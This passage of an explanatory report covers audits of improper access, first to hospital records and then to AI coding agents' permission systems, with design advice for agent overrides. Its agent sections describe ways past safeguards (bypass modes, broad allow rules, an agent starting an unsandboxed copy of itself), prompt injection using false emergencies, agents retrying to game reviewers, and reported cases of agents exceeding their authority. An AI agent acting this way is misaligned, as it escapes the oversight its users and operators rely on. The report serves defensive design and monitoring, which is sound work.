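The difference is very large, and chance can't plausibly explain it. It also fits the basic condition. The email raised employees' estimates of a and d, without increasing the penalty, by letting them know that the hospital had seen what they did and would probably see it again.

The email may, however, have worked more by explaining the rule than by causing fear. In the group that received no email, 313 of the 326 repeat accesses involved the same patient as the first access. Many of these employees may have been following a relative's or friend's treatment, perhaps without realizing that the hospital required written permission. Some employees who received the email may also have found another way to get the information, such as asking a colleague, which the trial would have missed.

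Everyone in the trial had already opened a record improperly, so the result doesn't show whether warnings or audits prevent a first offense. The result comes from one hospital, and employees flagged in July had only a few weeks to reoffend. The trial also didn't measure whether warned employees began to avoid records they needed for their work.

The study itself calls for some caution. Culbertson is the chief executive and co-founder of Protenus, which sells compliance analytics to healthcare organizations, according to HIPAA Journal. MedPath's *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists Protenus as lead sponsor and calls the trial randomized, whereas the published title calls it nonrandomized. The methods section also includes a sentence about hospitals' Medicaid costs that seems to belong to a different study.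 However, the reported counts and averages are consistent with each other, and some carelessness probably wouldn't account for an effect this large. A replication by researchers with no financial interest in the result would be more useful than further analysis of these 444 people.

Much of the other research relies on what employees say they would do. *Continuance compliance of privacy policy of electronic medical records*, for example, surveyed volunteers at a hospital about their motivation and habits. Surveys like this can help explain why people follow privacy rules, but they can't replace a count of what employees did after a warning.

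The email takes little effort to send, so it is reasonable for a hospital to try. It works best with software that rarely flags legitimate access. If most flags are false, as in the Norwegian illustration, most of the accusing emails would go to people who had only been doing their jobs.

### Patients as auditors

Patients can notice misuse that an auditor would miss. National health portals in Estonia, Denmark and Norway let patients see who has opened at least some of their records. A hospital auditor may see nothing odd in a nurse opening a patient's chart, but the patient may recognize the nurse as a neighbor or an ex-husband's new partner.

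The 2012 model by Blocki and colleagues can be used to estimate how much it could help to let patients check the access log. If internal audits catch a share v of violations, and outsiders discover a share p of the rest, the total chance of discovery is v + p × (1 − v). Suppose audits catch 1%, and 5% of the affected patients check the log, recognize the snooping and complain. The chance of discovery rises from 1% to about 6%, so the penalty needed for deterrence falls by about five-sixths.

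The improvement is greatest for one-time curiosity, which random audits hardly affect. People usually snoop on somebody they know, and that person is more likely to recognize the snooper's name. The 5% is an assumption, and the true share could be much lower. A country could estimate it from how many patients open their logs, how many complain and how many complaints are justified. To deter misuse, staff also have to know that patients look, and the hospital has to act on complaints.

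Patients will raise false alarms too. Much exceptional access is for office work, as at Norway's Sørlandet trust, and few patients would know the names of the staff who do it. Including each person's role and reason for access in the log would prevent some complaints. A patient who was unconscious in an emergency may also be alarmed to find that strangers opened their record, even though all of them were trying to help.

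### When the threat stops honest users

An audit that deters snooping may also deter people who have a good reason to override. Some staff in the Norwegian surveys already held back because of the log, and heavier penalties could make this worse.

The basic condition has a counterpart for honest users. Let f be the chance that an audit wrongly treats a proper override as misuse, and let h be the value of the override to the user. An honest user who weighs the expected penalty against this value will go ahead only if a × f × P is less than h.

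Suppose a hospital audits 10% of overrides, recognizes half of the misuse it audits, and mistakes 1% of the proper overrides it audits for misuse. Each misuse is worth $50 to a snooper, and each proper override is worth $20 to an honest user in saved time and trouble. The penalty then has to be above $1,000 to deter the snooper and below $20,000 to avoid deterring the honest user. If the hospital instead mistakes 25% of the proper overrides it audits for misuse, the upper limit falls to $800, and any penalty large enough to deter the snooper also deters the honest user.

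A higher audit rate or a heavier penalty doesn't solve this, because either one increases the threat to honest and dishonest users in the same proportion. The hospital can separate the two groups only by judging cases more accurately or by making an honest override worth more to the user, as Zhao and Johnson's rewards are meant to do.

The value of h may be low even when the override is important, because most of the benefit goes to the patient. Many doctors would still override out of duty or concern, motives the calculation leaves out. But wrongful blame is also most likely in emergencies, because the facts that would justify the override often go unrecorded.

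It therefore makes sense to begin by asking the user about the override, as a weekly team review does, and to keep severe penalties for cases with strong evidence, such as a false justification or repeated access after a warning. Hospitals could also promise not to punish honest mistakes about what counted as an emergency. A dishonest user could exploit that promise once or twice, but would find it harder to explain repeated emergency access to a neighbor's record.

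## Where can the checks on AI agents' actions be overridden today?

The threat of an audit deters people who have something to lose, but when an AI agent needs to get past a control, the requester is software. Either the agent's user or a second AI model decides whether to let it through. The best-documented cases involve coding agents, which write and run programs on a developer's computer. Two widely used ones are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

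Both products combine several checks:

- An approval prompt stops the agent until the user confirms an action.
- A sandbox is a restricted environment in which the operating system limits which files a command can change and which internet addresses it can reach.
- Rules list the commands that may always run, must always prompt or may never run.
- A risk classifier is a second AI model that reads a proposed action and allows or blocks it.

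Similar checks cover actions in the online accounts and apps that a user connects to the agent. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always requires approval for an app action that the app marks as destructive. This check protects the user only if the app's maker has marked the action.

### The ways past the checks

| | Claude Code | Codex | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve one action | Answer yes at the prompt | Approve once | Inline override |
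| Approve a class of actions | Choose "don't ask again" or write an allow rule | Approve the type for the session or write an allow rule | Standing bypass |
| Let actions run without prompts | Bypass mode | Full access, which also removes the sandbox | Standing bypass |
| Leave the sandbox | The agent retries a failed command outside it | The agent requests an escalation | Inline override, unless a rule already allows the command |
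| Let a model approve | Auto mode | Auto-review | Neither, since it only changes who decides |

Approving one action is much like clicking through the warning in Porto, except that in Porto the doctor who wanted the report also clicked the button. Here a person decides whether to allow what the agent requests, so the approval prompt is a small form of multi-party authorization, provided the person reads it.

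When a user approves a whole class of actions, no second party checks later actions in that class. OpenAI (2026), in an account of how its staff run Codex, says users can approve a type of action for the rest of a session. A written rule lasts until someone deletes it, and an "allow" rule in Codex lets matching commands run outside the sandbox without a prompt. Some rules are harmless, such as one at OpenAI that only lets Codex view proposed code changes. But a rule that allows every command starting with "python" lets Codex do almost anything, because such a command can run any Python program.

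Turning off approval prompts can either block the actions that would have needed approval or let them run. Codex users can turn off approval requests but keep the sandbox, in which case whatever the sandbox blocks stays blocked and the user is no longer asked to approve an exception. Claude Code's "dontAsk" mode similarly refuses any action that would otherwise prompt. Codex's full access mode and Claude Code's bypass mode let those actions run.

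Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends bypass mode only for isolated environments, where the agent can't damage the user's own system. In this mode, Claude Code still asks for permission before a few actions, such as deleting critical folders. The first time someone starts an interactive session in bypass mode, Claude Code shows a warning and asks them to accept responsibility for what the agent does. It saves the answer and never shows the warning again.

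Codex normally runs commands in a sandbox without network access. Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on. If the sandbox then can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code by default runs the commands without it.

When a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the agent may retry it outside. In manual mode the user gets a prompt, in auto mode the classifier decides, and in bypass mode the retry runs without approval. Anthropic warns that a rule allowing a command also approves its retry outside the sandbox. Someone who wrote the rule to avoid prompts has also let that command run outside the sandbox, perhaps without realizing it.

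### What administrators can lock, and what the log records

Companies can block most of these overrides. In Claude Code, administrators can disable bypass mode, auto mode and the retry outside the sandbox. A rule that forbids a command applies in every mode. A downloaded project can't turn on bypass or auto mode through its own settings files, which matters because its author may be a stranger.

Codex administrators can limit which sandbox modes and reviewers people use, and users can't override those limits. The settings OpenAI has published for its own staff don't include full access. Users can also change a check in a less obvious way. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes how an individual user can customize the policy that the automatic reviewer applies. Company requirements take precedence over the user's version, but only if the company has set some.

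Anthropic also treats some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, as "hard denies" that the auto mode classifier should never approve. This rule blocks the agent in auto mode, but a user can still switch to another mode or run the command personally.

Codex and Claude Code export their activity logs only if someone configures them to. Codex then records each approval or denial, whether a user or a setting made the decision, and the sandbox and approval settings at the start of a session. Claude Code records similar decisions, and Elastic, a company that makes log-analysis software, lists a separate entry for each change of permission mode.

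Niemi notes in a guide for Elastic that Claude Code, even with export on, leaves out the user's instructions and the details of each command by default. An auditor working from those defaults might see that somebody approved a command but not which one. The log for Cowork, another Anthropic agent, usefully separates one-time approvals from permanent ones. Newer versions also record the permission mode and the classifier's verdict.

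Claude Code also keeps session transcripts on the user's computer. In auto mode, a classifier blocks the agent from writing to them by default. Bypass mode has no classifier, so the transcripts from that mode, which an auditor would most want, are less protected.

### Users approve almost every prompt

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic sees the high rate as a sign that many people click without reading. It doesn't say how many prompts the figure is based on or what period it covers.

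A high approval rate alone can't show that reviewers are fatigued. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it gets, though it doesn't get tired. If almost all requests are safe, a careful reviewer will approve almost all of them.

Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, so they don't approve everything automatically. But users may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as wanting a different feature.

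As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing certain shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) to run without a prompt. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow "python" or something equally broad, but doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that allows almost any command.

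62% of users had tried bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began in bypass mode. Some of those sessions may have run in isolated environments, as Anthropic recommends, but the figures don't separate them. The 97% excludes every action that a rule or mode allowed without a prompt, so people must have looked at a smaller share of actions than the number of approvals suggests.

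*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of OpenAI's internal users allowed all commands starting with "python". One user's settings always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with no sandbox and no approvals, so the agent could use a standing exception to bypass both controls.

### Do people notice a dangerous request?

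Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers changed the text of one approval prompt to show a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing harmful. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits habituation, and it measures decisions instead of just glances at the screen. However, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start, which would explain some of the drop.

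The 13.6% may also be too low for developers on real projects. The testers worked in a test environment, had no code of their own to lose and knew they were being evaluated, so they could reasonably assume that nothing bad would happen. Anthropic was also arguing for a product change when it published the result. Even so, a developer would have to be several times more attentive than these testers to catch half of the dangerous commands.

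The study covers single sessions, so it doesn't show what happens over months of use. The growing share of users with allow rules suggests that people see fewer prompts as they gain experience, but Anthropic hasn't published figures that follow the same users over time.

### Developers let a second model decide

Anthropic and OpenAI responded by taking routine decisions away from the user. Anthropic introduced auto mode as a preview in March 2026 and opened it to all Claude Code users in July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). It became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans on August 14. OpenAI released Auto-review in April.

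*Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026) describes an option, added on August 7, that lets users delegate approvals to the reviewer without changing the settings file. By the end of August, Codex had also retired one of its stricter policies, which prompted users before every change, even inside the sandbox, according to *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026). People who used that policy to check each file edit now have to write their own rules.

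On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most of its apps on the same plans. Morph's *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions (2026)* (2026), a software vendor's list of changes, reports that Claude Code sessions in a terminal had been starting in auto mode on every plan since September 28 unless someone had set another mode. In its October notice, Anthropic still promised to email large customers before the change reached them, so the rollout may not have been as uniform as Morph's list suggests.

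Morph also lists a November 6 fix for a flaw that could hide part of a command from Claude Code's permission checks. Such a flaw is an unintended override, and it would leave no approval in the log because the software wouldn't detect that it had skipped anything.

In auto mode, Claude Code applies the user's rules first and generally lets the agent read files and edit those in its working folder. Most other actions go to the classifier. Claude Code suspends very broad rules, such as "python", because they would let commands skip the classifier. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. In an automated run with nobody to ask, the blocked action doesn't run.

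Users can override the classifier too. Claude Code lists recent denials and lets the user retry one with manual approval. In Codex, a user's override covers one retry of the exact action that was denied, and the reviewer checks the retry and can still refuse it. Codex's override is narrower than most hospital overrides, which generally let the user through whatever answer they give.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect on interruptions with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, a person would have had to review all 720 requests.

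### How well the second model does

The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands that Anthropic's testers saw, or 89%. It did much better than the testers, but every command in the comparison was dangerous, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Judging the result also requires knowing how often auto mode stops ordinary work. The closest figure comes from one customer, the payroll company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions include a denial. Anthropic doesn't report how many of those denials were mistaken.

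Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged, using only accounts that had opted in to sharing their data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the tester study because users chose their own mode and may have picked manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the software flagged in each mode.

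OpenAI's 99% approval rate comes partly from requests that users had already approved, so it shows that the reviewer rarely gets in the way, not that it makes the right decision. The reviewer correctly denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent did more than it should. Both companies therefore report missing about one in ten dangerous actions on tests of this kind, although the tests differ and each company graded its own product.

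Neither company presents its classifier as a guarantee. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Trębacz and colleagues say testers misled Auto-review into approving commands.

### How an agent differs from a person who asks for an override

An agent can easily produce a convincing reason for an override. OpenAI instructs Codex to attach a one-sentence explanation whenever it asks for extra privileges, according to a copy of its open-source code (*refactoring with_escalated_permissions to use SandboxPermissions instead*). In Buenos Aires, about half of the typed reasons were unreadable, so a reviewer could at least tell that those were useless. An agent's reason will almost always be readable and relevant, whether or not it is true.

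No one knows how often agents give false reasons. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intent could make a request that looks harmless, but they describe this as a limit of Auto-review and don't give a rate. Anthropic avoids part of the problem by showing the classifier only the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's actions. The classifier doesn't see the agent's own commentary, so it has to compare the action with what the user asked for.

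Agents also ask for permission far more often than people do. Anthropic estimates that developers must make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day in response to agents' prompts. In Central Norway, where overrides were already routine, people who used them did so about twice a day each.

An agent can also try again immediately after a refusal. If a classifier misses 7% of harmful requests and an agent gets three independent attempts before a person steps in, about 20% of such agents would get at least one request through. Real attempts would resemble one another, so the true figure is probably lower. The 7% comes from artificial attacks by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that tested auto mode for Anthropic. Anthropic warns that it isn't the rate in normal use.

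Retrying after a denial can be useful. Codex finds an acceptable solution more than half of the time, which is what its developers want. But Trębacz and colleagues watch for attempts to game the reviewer and stop the session after repeated denials. They note that an agent built to finish a task is under pressure to treat approval as another obstacle.

An attacker can invent an emergency in text that an agent reads. A web page or file may contain hidden instructions, an attack known as prompt injection, and a made-up deadline or outage could make them more persuasive. People also fall for false urgency, as the forged police requests showed, but an agent may read hundreds of pages from strangers during an ordinary task.

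Anthropic commissioned a test of this weakness from Trajectory Labs, an outside company, which ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each:

| Model and mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Three Claude models, auto mode | 0% |
| Recent Claude models, bypass mode | 0.09% on average |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, full access | 19.03% |

The GPT-5.6 Sol results show that agents can still act on a stranger's text, and that a reviewer greatly reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. The Claude results are little evidence of how well Anthropic's classifier works, because the models resisted nearly every attack without it. The test covered hidden instructions in general and didn't measure false emergencies separately. It also used a browser connection built for the test, without either company's own browser protections. OpenAI released a new version of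 Auto-review after the test.

Punishment doesn't work on agents as it does on staff, because a company can't fire an agent or take away its license. Stopping a session after repeated denials limits the damage but isn't a deterrent. Warning emails stopped nearly all repeat snooping at one hospital, but they worked on employees who remembered them. A new agent session may have no record of an earlier warning unless someone has put it in the instructions.

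Developers can change the model instead of sanctioning it. OpenAI trains Codex to follow its policies even when the sandbox is off, and a correction can reach every copy at once, whereas dismissing a nurse removes only one person. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a measure of how much such training reduces improper requests. Sanctions can still affect the person who runs the agent, and Claude Code's bypass warning places responsibility on that user.

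Agents also exceed their authority when nobody has tricked them. Inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. Anthropic also reports that when an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked both attempts. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in August 2026 on agents that went beyond their authorized scope. These reports show that the problem exists in current systems, but not how often it occurs in everyday use.

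### When the approver is an agent too

AI agents can now approve requests for access as well as make them. Google Cloud's Privileged Access Manager grants people and software temporary permissions on a company's cloud systems. Companies can make an agent identity, a login that belongs to an AI agent, one of the approvers. Google suggests using this to check requests automatically against the company's ticket system. The tool can also let agents raise their own access when an automated task needs it.

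The same tool can require a second approver. Whether an agent can fill that role depends on how independent it is of the requester. If both run on the same model and read the same ticket, the log will record two identities even though there may have been only one judgment. Google's centrally managed staff computers have a similar weakness.

If two reviewers each miss 10% of harmful requests and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% get past both. If they make the same mistakes, 10% still get through, so the second review adds no protection even though the log shows two approvals. An approver that only checks for a valid ticket is also weak, because the requesting agent may be able to open tickets itself.

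A human approver isn't necessarily better than a classifier. In Anthropic's tester study, testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. An alert specialist who saw three requests a day would probably do better than a tester on their fiftieth prompt, but the study didn't include any such specialists.

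Agents have some advantages as approvers. They are available at any hour, and a manager's presence doesn't make them uncomfortable. Anthropic's classifier also performed equally well in short and long sessions.

Anthropic and OpenAI separate the roles of requester and approver, but normally use their own models for both. Claude Code's classifier is usually a Claude model, and OpenAI's Auto-review agent is another Codex agent with a narrower job. Trębacz and colleagues argue that this separation helps because the reviewer doesn't have to finish the task. That is plausible, but they don't compare such a reviewer with one from another developer, which might make different mistakes.

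By default, Anthropic's auto mode blocks the agent from approving its own proposed code changes and from merging changes that no human has approved. Google's tool leaves more of these limits to the customer, who can let selected emergency responders act without waiting for approval. If a company put an agent on that list, the agent could declare an emergency and raise its own access, and nobody would check the claim until afterwards.

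## How should overrides on agent actions be designed and monitored?

A company that uses AI agents has to decide in advance which blocked actions someone may allow in an emergency, who may allow them, and how the override ends. No one seems to have published a trial of a complete override system for agents, so designers have to rely on tests of single parts, experience from hospitals and server operations, and official advice.

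That advice is recent. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced on May 1 that six agencies from five countries had released joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) updated its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) the same month. NIST, the US standards body, is further behind. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project page updated in October 2026, still lists controls for single agents and groups of agents as proposed. The published guidance is based more on expert judgment and company examples than on experiments.

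### Sort actions by harm and by what someone can undo

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Applied to overrides, that could look like this:

| When a control blocks the agent | Kind of action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One person can override, with an audit later | Limited harm, and someone can restore the earlier state | Restarting a test server |
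| Two people must agree to override | Serious harm, or only partial repair | Deleting customer data, writing to all customers |
| Hard stop | Severe harm, and no likely emergency in which the agent itself has to act | Changing its own permissions, erasing the override log |

Hard stops do less harm when they block agents than when they block doctors. The Philadelphia drug block left some patients waiting for medicine they needed, but if a control stops an agent completely, a person with the right access can usually still do the work directly, and the main loss is that person's time.

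Dayos, a Singapore automation company, sorted the work of its IT help desk in a similar way, according to IMDA. It scored each type of ticket on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review every step. An agent now handles 60% of tickets without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection of them biweekly. An engineer has to approve the fix for another 30%. The agent does no work on the last 10%, which include security changes.

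The Dayos example includes cost savings but no error rates, so it shows that sorting is practical but doesn't establish that it is safe. Dayos also treats access requests as fully reversible, which is doubtful, since people still know what they read before their access was withdrawn.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) defines reversibility more strictly. An action is exactly reversible only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the person or agent responsible can restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The paper sorts tools into five levels and places any tool the software doesn't recognize in the highest.

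People find it hard to agree on this sorting. Sufi rated 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and matched the scheme's draft labels for only 75 of them. Sufi chose a higher level for 67 of the others. Labels from the tools' makers can't simply be used instead. Among 481 tools, relying on those labels would have let 20 run without an approval that the draft scheme required, and would have required approval for 41 that the scheme let through.

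Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see where different rules would have paused them for approval. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action.

| Rule for asking | Attack actions stopped for approval | Approvals in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Only high-severity actions | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
| Every action that changes something | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
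| Reversibility levels, plus a guard against leaks | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |

The 11 extra catches in the last row all come from treating a web visit as a possible leak once the agent has read data. This adds only nine approvals, but the rule would still have stopped about 22% of all actions in the harmless runs, and people who get that many prompts may soon approve them from habit. The replay can't show what a person would have decided at each stop, and all the runs used one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

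It is cheaper to have a model judge only the unclear cases. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system for supervising web agents, developers mark each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. File uploads always need the user's approval, scrolling never does, and a model decides which clicks do. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) points out that overly coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones are hard to maintain. Magentic-UI's three categories are probably enough for most companies to begin with.

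The ability to undo an action also needs testing. In experiments by Waghmare and Sufi, restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the old text but also erased changes that someone else had made after the agent's edit. A program that compared the versions could undo the agent's edit and keep the later changes if the two were in separate paragraphs, but it did not try to resolve overlapping edits. An action that looks suitable for a one-person override may therefore become harder to undo the longer it waits for an audit.

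When an override requires two approvers, both should be human. The joint guidance accepts approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions and adds a human for high-stakes ones. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that assigning an action and its review to separate agents provides weaker guarantees than assigning them to separate humans. Getting a second person's approval takes time and requires someone to be awake, so it only makes sense for a small share of actions.

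### Should an agent be able to override, or only ask?

*AC4A* (2026), an access-control design for agents, supports the case for making agents ask for missing permissions rather than receive them automatically. It includes several ways for an agent to continue after a refusal. In the strictest, the agent asks the user for the missing permission. In the loosest, called "YOLO", a model works out what permission the agent lacks and grants it, and the agent retries until the action succeeds. The paper concludes that this mode is "not secure at all" beyond logging the permissions that the agent added.

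If an agent can override its own controls, instructions planted in a web page it reads can get it to do so, and the threat of an audit won't deter it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when an action needs human approval, and they advise against letting agents change their own privileges. IMDA says users generally shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves, which stops employees from using an agent to get around their own limits.

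The best argument against requiring a person to approve overrides is speed. If a faulty program starts deleting orders at three in the morning, an agent could stop it in seconds, while the engineer on call may need ten minutes to wake up and log in. Human approval also adds little safety if the person approves everything. In Anthropic's tester study, fewer than one in seven people refused an obviously dangerous command.

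*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) warns that highly capable systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more permissions. A company could guard against this by forbidding agents even to request permissions, so that a blocked agent stops and reports what it couldn't do. The agent then has no chance to argue for more access, but someone has to work out what permission the task needs.

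On balance, the agent should only ask a person for an override, not use one itself. Companies can avoid much of the delay by giving the agent ordinary permission to take a short list of emergency actions, such as pausing a program it manages. These actions should reduce what is running or who has access, and someone should check beforehand that pausing is safe, since stopping a payment system or a hospital server can do harm. Any emergency action that isn't on the list has to wait for a person. No one has published a comparison of agents that can override with agents that can only ask, so nobody knows how much damage that wait would cause or prevent.

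### Make each override small and temporary

An override should cover one agent, one target and one kind of action, and end after a set time or number of actions, whichever comes first. For example, an engineer might let an agent restart two named servers, up to four times, within 15 minutes. The system then restores the control automatically. If someone has to remember to restore it, the override will sometimes become a standing bypass.

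The limit on the number of actions matters much more for agents than for people. An engineer typing commands might run 20 in 15 minutes, but an agent that acts once a second could run 900. A time limit copied from a system for human administrators therefore leaves an agent almost unrestricted.

Official advice supports short-lived permissions. IMDA recommends permissions that last for a set time or session and that an agent can't pass on, with a defined process for getting more. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete. They also describe how a limit can fail if software checks permissions only when it starts, because an attacker can keep using an old "allow" decision that should no longer apply. The system therefore has to check the override before every action.

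Two company examples from IMDA differ in how long an approval lasts. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, authorizes its payroll agent for one monthly cycle at a time, with a cap on the total bank transfer, and uses secure hardware to block anything outside those limits. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, asks again in each session before editing files, but a user's approval of a shell command can be permanent for that project or command. CodeBuddy asks again if a later command looks suspicious, so its safety depends on how well it detects suspicious commands.

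Tight limits can interrupt a repair. An agent whose permission expires halfway through changing a database may leave the data in a worse state than before. The system should warn the agent's supervisor before the limit and either finish the current step or reverse it. If the work needs more time, someone should grant a new override, so that the log shows how long the emergency lasted. The case studies don't measure which limits work best. A company could start with the number of actions its engineers needed in past incidents and adjust from there.

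### Require a reason that software can check

A free-text reason for an override is weak evidence when an agent may have written it. The person overriding should have to select an existing alert or ticket, and software should check that the alert or ticket was open before the request, that it concerns the same system and that the requesting agent didn't create it. Google already links its staff's reasons to tickets in this way.

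*An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) describes a design for health records in which emergency access requires verified evidence of the patient's condition, and the system releases only the records relevant to that emergency. The same principle would suit agents well. A disk-space alert on one server could justify deleting temporary files there, but not reading the customer database.

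Checking the alert proves only that something happened. An attacker may cause a real fault to trigger a real alert, and an agent may respond to a real fault with the wrong action. IMDA suggests requiring people who approve or reject high-risk actions to write their own justification. This is useful alongside a ticket if the person has to explain why this particular action will help, but much less useful if they paste in an explanation drafted by the agent.

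New kinds of emergency won't have an alert yet, and the ticket system may be down. The override should still work in these cases, but the system should mark the reason as unchecked, apply tighter limits and send the case to the front of the audit queue. Google says it has used checkable reasons in server operations. The health design is a proposal, and no published results show how many false requests from agents such a check would catch.

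### Keep the log away from the agent

The software that enforces the control should write the override log, and the agent should have no way to change the log. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend isolating agents so that they can't write to logs, and holding any request to delete audit records until a human approves it. In their example, a malicious employee tells an agent that installs security updates to apply a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it to.

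*AgenticOS* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, records who confirmed an action, what the confirmation covered, the result, and which version of the policy applied. Without the policy version, an auditor reading the log after a rule change can't tell whether the person overrode the old rule or the new one.

The order of events in the log also matters. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies what a company can learn from its logs before it makes an agent's controls stricter. Suppose an agent took four steps and did some damage, and a stricter control would have stopped it at the third. If the log records only the damage, nobody can tell whether the control would have prevented it or come too late, and more entries of the same kind don't help. In the paper's experiments, leaving out the timing increased by up to 2.5 times the highest level of harm that couldn't be ruled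 out.

Detailed logs fill up with long, repetitive text from the agent, which makes them hard to use, according to the joint guidance. They may also contain passwords or customer data. Still, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats the audit record as a precondition for meaningful enforcement. A user who thinks an agent acted wrongly needs to find out who authorized the action and what information influenced it.

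An alert should go to a named person, with a deputy for holidays, and never to the person who made the override. Shared mailboxes work poorly because everyone can assume that somebody else is reading them. If every override triggers an immediate alert, the named person will soon learn to ignore them. Immediate alerts should be kept for two-person overrides, overrides with unchecked reasons, and anything that can't be undone after a day or two. The rest can wait in a queue. Zhao and colleagues used agents in a sandbox to test what a log has to contain, but nobody has tested how quickly a named person notices a bad override. A company could easily find out by staging a few.

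### Keep a way in when the approval system fails

If the approval system fails, agents should stop. IMDA suggests denying an agent's action by default when supervisors are unreachable or when no approval policy covers it. People still need a way to act, which is what Google's offline lockout keys are for.

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a version of this for agents. The broker is software that stands between the agents and the systems they change, and it refuses any action it can't verify. If a network failure makes verification impossible, a certified human operator can sign an emergency request under a separate policy. The agents never have access to the operator's credentials. Every use triggers an alert and leaves a permanent record. The paper includes a mathematical proof that the broker limits what agents can do, but the proof doesn't cover this human route. The safety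 of that route depends on how well the company protects the operators' keys.

Designers disagree about how many people should have to approve emergency access. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) argues for accounts that have no permanent powers. Several people approve each use, and the powers expire after a very short time. This protects better against a stolen account, but it depends on an approval service that may have just failed. A company could use this method for ordinary emergencies and keep a sealed key for when the approval service is down.

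Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which sets technical standards for government, lists kill switches, rollback and restoring the last known safe state among the recovery mechanisms for agents. A rehearsal should test all of these together. The team turns off the approval service in a test environment and checks that the agents stop, that a person can get in, and that the log still records what they do. The first check matters because some software keeps running when a safeguard fails, as Claude Code does by default when its sandbox can't start.

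Stopping all agents interrupts useful work, especially at companies that rely on them heavily. Rehearsals also take staff time. Cloudflare and others have rehearsed emergency access for people, but there are no published results from similar drills in which agents lost their approval system halfway through a task.

### What to measure

Five measures cover most of what a manager needs to know:

- The override rate is the number of overrides divided by all actions that met the control.
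- The audit share is the percentage of overrides that someone audited within a set time.
- The emergency share is the percentage of audited overrides that the auditor judged to be real emergencies.
- The repeat share is the percentage of overrides that used the most common reason.
- Concentration is the percentage that came from the busiest user, agent or rule, calculated separately for each.

A change in any of them can have a good or a bad explanation.

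| Measure | A rise could mean | A fall could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | An outage, a rule that no longer fits the work, or agents trying riskier things | A repaired rule, people giving up on necessary work, or an unlogged route |
| Audit share | More time for audits, or more careless ones | A backlog, perhaps after a busy week |
| Emergency share | Fewer routine overrides, or more lenient auditors | Overuse, or stricter auditors |
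| Repeat share | A gap in the rules, or copied reasons | A repaired rule, or agents rewording the same reason |
| Concentration | One person on call, a faulty agent or a stolen account | Work spread more evenly, or a habit that has spread to everyone |

The deadline for auditing an override should leave time to repair any damage. If a company keeps backups for seven days, an auditor who discovers a wrongful deletion on the eighth day can't reverse it.

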